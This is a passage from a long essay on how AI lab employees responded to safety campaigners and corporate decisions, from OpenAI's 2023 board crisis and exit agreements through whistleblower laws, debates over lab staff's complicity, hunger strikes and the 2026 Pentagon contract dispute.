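Money was another factor. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and employees expected to sell some of their shares at that price. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on a Business Insider report, says staff disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft partly because they could lose that money. Some admitted afterwards that the threat to go there had been a bluff. The threat was still credible, because Microsoft had promised jobs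 to anyone who came, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was publicly offering to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

Many also feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that he signed to save OpenAI from destruction. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had nevertheless supported his return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. In remarks carried by Gizmodo, Toner said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman and ruin, and that many were afraid of him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Several employees told Business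 Insider they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech.

Nobody can say how much each motive counted. When 97% of a company signs a list that the boss will read, the last few hundred signatures are weak evidence of conviction. The people whose work was safety seem to have signed less readily. One paper on interpreting language models had nine authors still at OpenAI, and a count made when roughly 90% of the company had signed found that only five of them had, though nine people is a tiny sample. Leike did not sign, and neither did Aschenbrenner, who described "pressure to do so". But Leike said publicly that the board should resign, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that the directors had probably lost too much of the staff's trust to continue. He objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

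Even OpenAI's safety researchers did not defend the safety-minded directors. The directors had given them no argument to use, and nobody had asked the staff to vote for or against caution. Still, campaigners who had thought of insiders as allies learned that most were loyal to the company first. They also learned that a threat to leave can be powerful when outsiders back it. Here the outsiders were OpenAI's business partners. Microsoft's job offer made the threat possible, and investors were preparing to sue the board. The episode easily meets the test for outside influence on insiders, because the employees' letter relied on Microsoft's offer.

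### The argument about being friendly

Effective altruists argued on their online forum about the failure of the cooperative strategy. One contributor, whose job was to be "a friendly face of AI safety", wrote that the movement had bet tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade on ingratiating itself with OpenAI. The contributor said the movement had avoided useful actions that might look hostile, hoping that board seats would bring influence. As measured pushback, the contributor proposed an open letter about Altman's conduct, an investigation of past allegations against him, and more government scrutiny of OpenAI and Microsoft.

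The last suggestion concerned employees. The contributor knew many people who had signed the staff letter without waiting to hear the board's reasons, and planned "a gentle but probing conversation" with each of them. The contributor reasoned that one would think less of a friend at ExxonMobil who threatened to resign unless the company sacked its environmental overseers. But the contributor also warned against alienating people the movement had to work with, and did not intend to push hard enough to damage the friendships.

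Commenters disagreed about whether this was wise. One pointed out that parts of the plan were not gentle, and that Altman had just outplayed two senior members of the movement, so the movement should pick an easier fight. Another replied that those two had lost inside OpenAI, where Microsoft and the staff had reasons to race ahead, and that politicians had different incentives. A third thought friendliness had already done damage, because ordinary people could not understand why anyone who feared extinction would work for the companies causing the risk.

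Part of the case for restraint was that the safety community was much smaller than the community building the models. For this reason Agrippa, a forum user who was open to shunning lab researchers, doubted that it could work and thought it might only drive people away from safety work. A LessWrong commenter described how hostility could backfire inside a company: staff who already had doubts would leave, those who stayed would be more committed, and weak criticisms would make them dismiss better ones. This account is close to what Ashforth and Kreiner's theory of dirty work predicts, and it shares Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics.

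A month before the OpenAI crisis, Connor Leahy and Gabe had attacked the cooperative strategy for a different reason. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company that favoured stopping the race to human-level AI. The two complained that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop, but publicly backed only what seemed achievable in order to keep their influence. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

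Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models reach defined levels of danger. Anthropic had published one in September 2023. They said that Amodei had used the idea to make a moratorium look extreme, and that companies quoted the moderates against them in meetings. If so, tactful insiders and their friends were making confrontational campaigners' work harder, which is the radical flank effect in reverse.

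One commenter replied that Leahy and Gabe's definition of lying was too broad, since somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another suspected that many of the supposed liars simply did not believe that progress should stop, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would mistake disagreement for concealment. Leahy and Gabe offered only their memory of private conversations as evidence of what these people believed. A more sympathetic reader cited Altman's sworn testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. When a senator quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, Altman talked about jobs. Pressed on his worst fear, he said it was causing "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction in that testimony, but two weeks later he signed a public statement that did.

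The practical case for tact toward AI companies looked weaker after November 2023, though the moral case was unaffected. Safety advocates had gained the most through tact on OpenAI's board, and they lost that influence within days.

### Leike, the exit agreements and the right to warn

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Explaining his departure in a widely read series of posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aschenbrenner also told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep its 20% promise. The Superalignment team dissolved. Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, to do similar work.

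Aschenbrenner's exit shows what an insider risked by complaining through official channels. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident he sent it to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him for leaking, because he had shared a document of safety ideas with three outside researchers, something he said colleagues did all the time. Before the firing, a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal and what he had been doing during the board crisis. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, warned that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, although OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later.

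On 17 May, two days after Leike resigned, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper explained why departing staff said so little. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. According to the passage Willison (2024) reproduced, anyone who refused to sign could lose shares already earned, "likely worth millions of dollars". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the contract as requiring signatories to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Aschenbrenner, who left just before his shares would have started to vest, turned down almost $1 million in equity to avoid signing.

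Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. He said it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as chief executive. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the apology alongside Piper's next story, which published company documents. Altman had signed some of the documents that gave OpenAI power over employees' equity. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested shares and to release former staff from the ban on criticism. Sceptics pointed out that nobody could confirm whether everyone had been released, because anyone still bound by the terms could not say so.

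This is the clearest case of outside influence in these two years. Former employees knew about the terms but could not safely describe them. A journalist did, and the company gave way within days. Gizmodo had played a similar role in the Project Maven dispute by publishing what Google's employees could not, but here the reporting also removed one of the main things keeping insiders quiet.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signers had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI all withheld their names, and the only named signer with a current job at a frontier lab was Neel Nanda of DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

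1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding pay they have already earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns in public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

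OpenAI had largely conceded the first of these before the letter appeared, a change Platformer attributed to Vox's reporting. The company also had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but that is much less than a route to regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it welcomed "rigorous debate" but made no commitments. Platformer's writer sympathised with the signers but thought that letters like theirs did not connect general alarm to any particular product or decision. The writer predicted that readers would interpret the letter according to what they already thought of AI safety.

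OpenAI continued to dismantle its safety teams. Late in 2024 it told Rosie Campbell that it was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of human-level AI. It offered the members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and left.

### Protesters at the time

Very few people were protesting. Elmore, then organising demonstrations in San Francisco, described handling communications as "a one woman show". The February 2024 protest outside OpenAI mainly demanded an end to building human-level AI. A smaller demand was for OpenAI to refuse military work, after the company dropped a ban on it from its usage policy. Elmore had first told protesters that OpenAI had changed its charter, its founding statement of principles, which would have been much more serious. She corrected the mistake with the protesters she could reach and went ahead with the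 protest. Another campaigner thought that was not enough. It was a bad mistake to make in front of OpenAI employees, who would have known the difference.

On 13 May 2024 PauseAI held small protests in several countries ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures from OpenAI over the next two days. Apart from the timing, nothing suggests that the protests caused the departures. Leike complained about computing power and priorities, which had been going wrong for months, and Aschenbrenner had left the company weeks earlier. The exit agreements became public because former staff talked to a journalist. The departures more clearly influenced the campaigners, who have used them as evidence against OpenAI ever since.

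### Employees and California's SB 1047

In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company, asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, made them liable for some catastrophic harms and protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic had asked for changes, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but stopped short of endorsing it.

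That made signing much harder for some employees than for others. An engineer at Anthropic who signed was more or less agreeing with their employer, while one at OpenAI was asking a politician to overrule theirs. Many more people signed this letter than Right to Warn, perhaps because it asked them to support a law without accusing anyone.

Outside campaigners helped make the employees' letter possible by sponsoring the bill it supported. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice and the advocacy organisation Economic Security California Action. It is less clear whether campaigners persuaded anyone to sign, since many of the signers had presumably worried about catastrophic risks for years. Because the sponsors were lobbying politicians, they had no need to call anyone at the labs complicit.

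Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

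## 2025: the argument over whether lab staff are complicit

After OpenAI broke up its main safety teams, some campaigners stopped asking how safety researchers could do more good inside a frontier lab and began asking whether they should work there at all. Elmore told lab staff to be ashamed. Other critics tried to give specific reasons why, which a researcher could check and dispute, and in 2025 a number of people at the labs responded to them.

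### The premises

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training programme AI Safety Camp, made an early version of the argument in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Ellen's complaint began with the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. The board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and product engineering, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours staff, they removed one listing, and nine months later Ellen published the letter.

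Ellen also objected to the jobs that really were about safety. A lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and avoid stricter rules. Safety research can also speed up product development. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions help engineers turn it into something customers will pay for, and research on a dangerous ability may give colleagues ideas for building it.

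Ellen also did not believe that safety researchers change what their companies do. Competitive pressure had led DeepMind to merge with Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, OpenAI to release ChatGPT in partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic to promise investors a model ten times more capable. She argued that managers can move safety researchers to other work, which they must accept or leave, and that long hours among highly paid colleagues weaken their judgement. Finally, she claimed that engineers make models more complex, and connect them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone can invent general ways to contain them.

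If all this is true, safety work at a lab does more harm than good. Blaming a researcher who does some good there for everything else the lab does takes a further moral premise, roughly that nobody should join a harmful enterprise even to improve it. Joe Carlsmith rejected that premise when he moved to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he guessed that the company was good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. But he did not think his decision depended on this. He knew people working on safety at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and thought they were right to be there.

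### Replies to Ellen

80,000 Hours answered that a lab job, even one unrelated to safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Commenters gave more practical reasons to work at a lab. An employee can see what a company is doing even without the power to stop it. Researchers who build more capable models may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. Written objections leave a record that could matter later, and only an employee can blow the whistle.

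Another commenter argued that if a person worried about AI turns down a job at a lab, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the lab as a whole will become less worried. By this reasoning, even a job making models more powerful is worth taking, and it may be better than a safety job, since colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an ordinary engineer's.

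Ellen was unmoved and asked why, if employees could blow the whistle, none of them had done so: "If not now, when?" If others would take the jobs, Ellen preferred the labs to hire "less talented sketchy-looking people" because, as the commenter had conceded, weaker recruits would make the companies look less safe. Ellen also thought it was a mistake to consider each job separately. One refusal would achieve little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would learn that something was wrong.

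### Which premises can be tested

The claim about products has the best support. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind, and it later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use. Whether this did harm depends on how soon others would have found the method, which nobody can measure. Lab staff have also provided evidence for the claim. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, wrote in 2025 that much of the work of finishing a commercial model is getting it to do what people want, and that a company could easily present this to politicians as alignment research.

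Nanda was answering the idea that safety researchers could stop the race by resigning together, but his point also weakens the claim about reputation, as do events at OpenAI. After Leike and Sutskever left, Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by that August, including co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI's reputation for caution suffered badly, yet its sales grew rapidly, so the company had little need for any cover safety researchers were giving it.

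Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, a log of articles with excerpts, includes an analyst's argument that OpenAI lost its lead partly by "bleeding huge amounts of talent to Anthropic". The analyst thought Anthropic could offer researchers the chance to build a "machine god" while seeing themselves as people who care about the dangers. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits Leike's move to Anthropic, where Schulman also went. Surveys of recruits could test it properly.

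It is hard to tell whether insiders change decisions. OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and the end of the team it was meant for are evidence that they don't. But a researcher who quietly persuades a manager to delay a release can seldom say so, while one who fails may resign and speak publicly. The public record therefore probably understates insiders' influence, by an unknown amount.

The replacement argument fit OpenAI poorly in one respect, because the company moved the remaining members of Leike's team into other groups, leaving no equivalent post to fill. The evidence also does not clearly support the fear that successors would care less. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

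### Do safety researchers owe the public a statement?

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed researchers who had joined labs to reduce the danger but privately wanted a ban on superintelligent AI. They asked these researchers to say so publicly and to press their employers to allow it without retaliation, but did not ask anyone to resign. They wrote that everyone else in the field should praise those who join a lab and speak out, and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

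Bagiński and Buteau compared the problem to a hunt in which a group can catch a stag only if everybody takes part, while anyone can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter settles for a rabbit unless he knows the others want the stag. By the same reasoning, politicians will not risk much for an international agreement while the experts seem content to race. They suggested that researchers could say, without betraying their colleagues, that they work hard for their company and hope it wins if somebody must, but support a law that stops all the companies.

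Buteau described similar conversations with several friends at labs. In each, Buteau asked for a public statement, and the friend feared losing face with colleagues, or even losing their job. Buteau replied that asking for a limit on every company was more loyal to the employer than asking for voluntary limits. The friend agreed that this was logical, but said "the vibes are all wrong".

Nanda disagreed with most of the post. He thought a ban was politically hopeless and did not believe alignment was so hard that every other plan would fail. He expected a public call for a ban to either go unnoticed or annoy people whose cooperation he needed. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers", and was sure this had already happened to some extent after the departures from OpenAI and the attempt to remove Altman. He suggested writing internal memos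 instead of making public statements. He also asked readers to "remember that disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that he was corrupt.

MIRI's Nate Soares, who argued with Nanda at length, wanted less than Nanda supposed. He suggested that a researcher on a podcast could mention in passing that the whole situation is mad and that it would be better to stop. Nanda explained that big companies usually require permission for interviews and would probably stop giving it to an employee who caused trouble. Soares thought a company that withdrew permission over such a remark was using its researchers to reassure the public, and that a researcher there should probably work somewhere else. Both men were mostly guessing at what a company would do, though Soares pointed out that Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic.

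They also disagreed about numbers. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would call for shutting everything down. Soares thought a dozen respected people in one lab would be enough to change what colleagues felt able to say. More than a thousand employees signed a milder request in July 2026.

Several lab employees stated their positions under the post. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished the companies could coordinate to avoid it. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and said a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be an improvement. This person stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed valuable, but would probably have quit if many people at other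 labs had felt the same way. An OpenAI employee was happy to be speeding up the technology and opposed a pause, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

The post prompted these statements, and the Anthropic employee said they wrote theirs to make such bluntness normal. This is a small but definite case of outsiders influencing insiders, though it changed what the insiders published more than what they believed, since Gao had been saying the same thing for some time.

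The demand that readers distrust silent researchers was less successful. One commenter called it an attempted threat by proxy and refused to cooperate. Bagiński and Buteau had hoped to embarrass researchers into speaking, but to this reader, at least, speaking now looked like giving in. Fear already kept some people quiet. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even at a time when they didn't much mind whether they left OpenAI.

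### Whether Anthropic can be trusted

Much of the case for working at a lab depended on Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded as a more careful company. The campaigner Mikhail Samin accepted part of that case. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he wrote "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must", but told people not to work there on making models more capable, arguing that Anthropic's part in the race would make everyone die sooner.

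In late November 2025 Samin published a much longer attack on Anthropic's leaders. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early investor in Anthropic, had left a conversation with Amodei believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Another early investor had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was ahead of its rivals. Samin also accused the company of working to weaken safety bills in California and New York, quietly loosening its responsible scaling policy, and hiding non-disparagement terms in severance agreements until the scandal at OpenAI.

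People largely agreed on some of the facts but disagreed about what they showed. Anthropic employees had told one of the company's critics that staying behind the frontier was "never an explicit commitment". An outside researcher who thought pushing the frontier had probably been good for the world still said Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest about it or bad at predicting their own behavior. Another outsider called the word "untrustworthy" too crude because it left unclear which standard Anthropic had failed or how other companies compared.

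Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called the company a great place to contribute to safety, even outside the safety teams, and said that non-public information, which readers could not check, pointed "in very different directions" from Samin's evidence. Before joining and again later, he had also written down what would make him quit, including a severe or wilful breach of the scaling policy. When Anthropic rewrote that policy in 2026 and dropped some of its promises, critics asked him whether this counted. He replied that changing a policy is different from violating it and that the new version was better. He may be right, but his condition gives outsiders little reassurance if the company can avoid a breach by rewriting the policy.

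The two men also disagreed about how much influence insiders have, and each took the position one would expect from the other. Samin wrote that Anthropic had behaved better than its rivals over SB 1047 only because of pressure from its own staff. Hatfield-Dodds said that was false. If Samin is right, employees changed the company's position on an important bill, which rarely happens according to the complicity argument.

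Drake Thomas, who trains models at Anthropic, found it "extremely implausible" that its leaders were conspiring to deceive the staff, partly because so many staff had quit OpenAI over such conduct. Thomas thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs, reported things selectively, or failed to notice what less committed employees were doing. Thomas wanted critics to help employees work out which parts of the company to rely on.

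Thomas had already done some of that checking. He had paid Delaware $60 for the March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and published it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, appoints some of the directors. Thomas found a clause, added since 2023, that might prevent those directors from taking certain steps by themselves, possibly including firing the chief executive. He said this lowered his estimate of the trust's power. He had also pledged half his shares to charity and thought money affected his judgement very little. He worried more about the influence of a stable, high-status job and a social circle full of colleagues, which is close to what Ellen had said about lab life.

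### The hunger strikes

At the start of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing more powerful AI, and in a letter he asked Amodei to do everything he could to end the AI race. He went without food for about a month. Trazzi started a few days later outside DeepMind in London and stopped after a week, after nearly fainting. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him there, lasted a little over two weeks.

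Trazzi's demand was narrower than Reichstadter's. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs agreed to do the same. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei met the strikers. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that safety and responsible governance had always been priorities.

Some employees did stop to talk. Trazzi wrote that one at DeepMind thought extinction was more likely than not, but worked there because it was among the most safety-focused companies. If Trazzi, the only source for that conversation, reported it accurately, the employee already accepted the strikers' view of the danger and justified the job by comparing DeepMind with worse places. Ashforth and Kreiner describe this defence in their work on stigmatised jobs. The hunger strike gave the employee no reason to doubt the comparison.

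No employee of either company is known to have resigned or spoken out because of the strikes. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but Hassabis did not mention the strike, and he had long favoured international cooperation on AI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

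The clearest case in 2025 of an insider taking an outsider's side came about because OpenAI subpoenaed its critics. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure, the company sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode (the youth group behind SB 1047), the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project (a small watchdog).

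On 10 October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time in August to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. It asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company was entitled to ask who was funding its opponents. Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode. Kwon's explanation does not obviously account for the request for messages with legislators, which came while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, a California AI bill.

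Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, answered Calvin the same day. He said he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career", and that what Calvin described "doesn't seem great". He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Because Achiam was replying directly to Calvin's account, this is an unusually clear case of an outsider influencing an insider.

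Achiam objected because he thought OpenAI was bullying people. He could do so as someone who believed in its mission, without accepting any claim about extinction or feeling guilty about his job. He kept his position for the time being, and when OpenAI closed his team in February 2026, it made him its chief futurist.

### Whistleblower law

Eleven days before Calvin's posts, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the act. They also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more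 than $1 billion of damage, in ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors and officers about reports every quarter. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

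The protection is much narrower than the Right to Warn signers wanted. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover the frightened engineer whom Ellen's critic thought the most persuasive witness. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators. Contact with outside evaluators became an issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. California's older law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

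A federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. It would protect current staff, former employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or national security, even where no law had been broken. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use contracts to waive these rights. Grassley's bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where it appears to have stayed.

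## February and March 2026: the Pentagon dispute

The next dispute to stir up employees across the AI labs was about military contracts and had little to do with extinction. Anthropic, whose leaders Samin had attacked a few months earlier, had gone further into military work than its rivals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, and that defence agencies used Claude extensively. The company ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human's approval.

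The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes". Its officials denied planning mass surveillance or a rapid move to autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the terms or be labeled a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. On Thursday Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" (Local News Matters, 2026).

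### "We Will Not Be Divided"

That same Thursday, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter in Anthropic's support. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the military use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. The organisers checked that every signer was a current employee but let people withhold their names, and about half did.

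The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI while it threatened Anthropic. A company that refused alone could expect to lose the work to a rival, so each had a reason to accept if it thought the others would. Employees were in a similar position, since an OpenAI engineer who urged managers to refuse would sound naive if Google was about to accept. The signers wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" and, in the next sentence, which Reece (2026) reproduced, that the letter was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity". Staff and executives at each company could see from the public count how many people at the other would support a refusal. Anonymous signatures served this purpose nearly as well as named ones because the organisers had verified them.

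Bagiński and Buteau had used the stag hunt to describe the same problem to safety researchers in 2025, but they wanted each researcher to speak out individually. The Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter together, so nobody had to go first alone. Axios counted more than 200 signatures on the first evening in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Two days later, the technology site Mr Branding published a full breakdown in *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan gave a later total in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

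| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 | Axios |
| Friday 27 February | Almost 400 | More than 50 | More than 450 | Engadget |
| Saturday 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| By 10 March | Not given | Not given | Nearly 900 | Nolan |

TechRadar later put the total at almost a thousand. Google employees supplied about six in seven of Saturday's signatures, but they made up only about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees of its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 93 signers were about 1% of the company or more. Both shares were far below the roughly 6% of Google staff who had signed against Project Maven in 2018, but the new letter had the advantage of signatures from employees of competing companies. In July more than a thousand people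 signed another cross-company letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

The letter gave employees information about one another, but it couldn't bind any executive. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI was pursuing its own contract.

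### OpenAI's contract

Altman told his staff about the talks before he told the public. In a memo on Thursday evening, he wrote that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, but that he wanted to see whether OpenAI could reach a classified deal that fitted its principles. He acknowledged that this might not "look good" in the short term.

On Friday afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI held an all-staff meeting soon afterwards. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting, based on a source who was there and a summary of it. Altman said that the government would let OpenAI run its own safeguards, would not force a model to do something it refused to do, and was willing to put the company's red lines in the contract. An OpenAI official said that relations with Anthropic had broken down because Amodei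 had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Hegseth announced the designation within minutes of his deadline passing, and Altman announced a deal that evening.

On Saturday OpenAI published part of the contract, and critics soon pointed out weaknesses. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Amodei later pointed out that Hegseth could change that policy by himself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) answered that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen it. Charles Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was probably right about surveillance law but not about the Pentagon's policies on weapons.

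OpenAI also relied on technical limits. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, software would screen requests, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would monitor how the military used the system. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said publicly that people at Anthropic had expected too much from contract language. Leo Gao, who also works on alignment there, publicly disagreed and called the apparent restrictions "window dressing", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). Gao and other lab employees had already publicly criticised the race to superintelligence in 2025.

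### Chalk, a boycott and three dozen protesters

By Friday morning, people had chalked messages at Anthropic's offices praising its "courage". By the evening, Mission Local (2026) reported, others were writing on the pavement around OpenAI's headquarters. They drew a red line that appeared to run around the whole building, a visual pun on the phrase both companies were using for their limits. They also wrote "Don't help the government spy on Americans", "Take a stand for civil liberty" and "Do no evil", a version of Google's old motto.

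Most of these messages assumed that someone inside could still do the right thing. "Show the contract" was the most useful, because an employee could repeat it in a meeting without seeming disloyal. OpenAI published an extract the next day, but the message may not have been the reason, since Altman's announcement gave so little detail that many people must have wanted to see the terms.

QuitGPT's protest at the same address on Tuesday 3 March was harsher, with a chant of "Quit your job!", but not uniformly hostile. One organiser, in a cardboard robot mask, told Platformer that he had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies, and that "We came to build tech that makes people free!" Other protesters had chalked "Technology in service of humanity, not war", which is close to how OpenAI describes its mission.

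The roughly three dozen protesters included a retired teacher who hated billionaires, a climate worker concerned about data centres' water use, and David Krueger, a computer scientist who expects AI to kill everyone and wanted to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer doubted that the protesters were a coalition. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude.

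The boycott was much larger than the street protest. mayaakim's *Same Stance, Different Dance* reports that around 2.5 million people pledged to join. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose to 775% above their usual level. Pledges are easy to make, however, and QuitGPT itself claimed only about 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Downloads are a firmer measure, and Claude passed ChatGPT that weekend to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, though this does not show how many people left ChatGPT.

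The contract was only one cause of the anger. QuitGPT had begun before it, and Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) presented the backlash as a consequence of siding with the president. No employee is known to have resigned on the spot in response to the chant.

### What moved OpenAI

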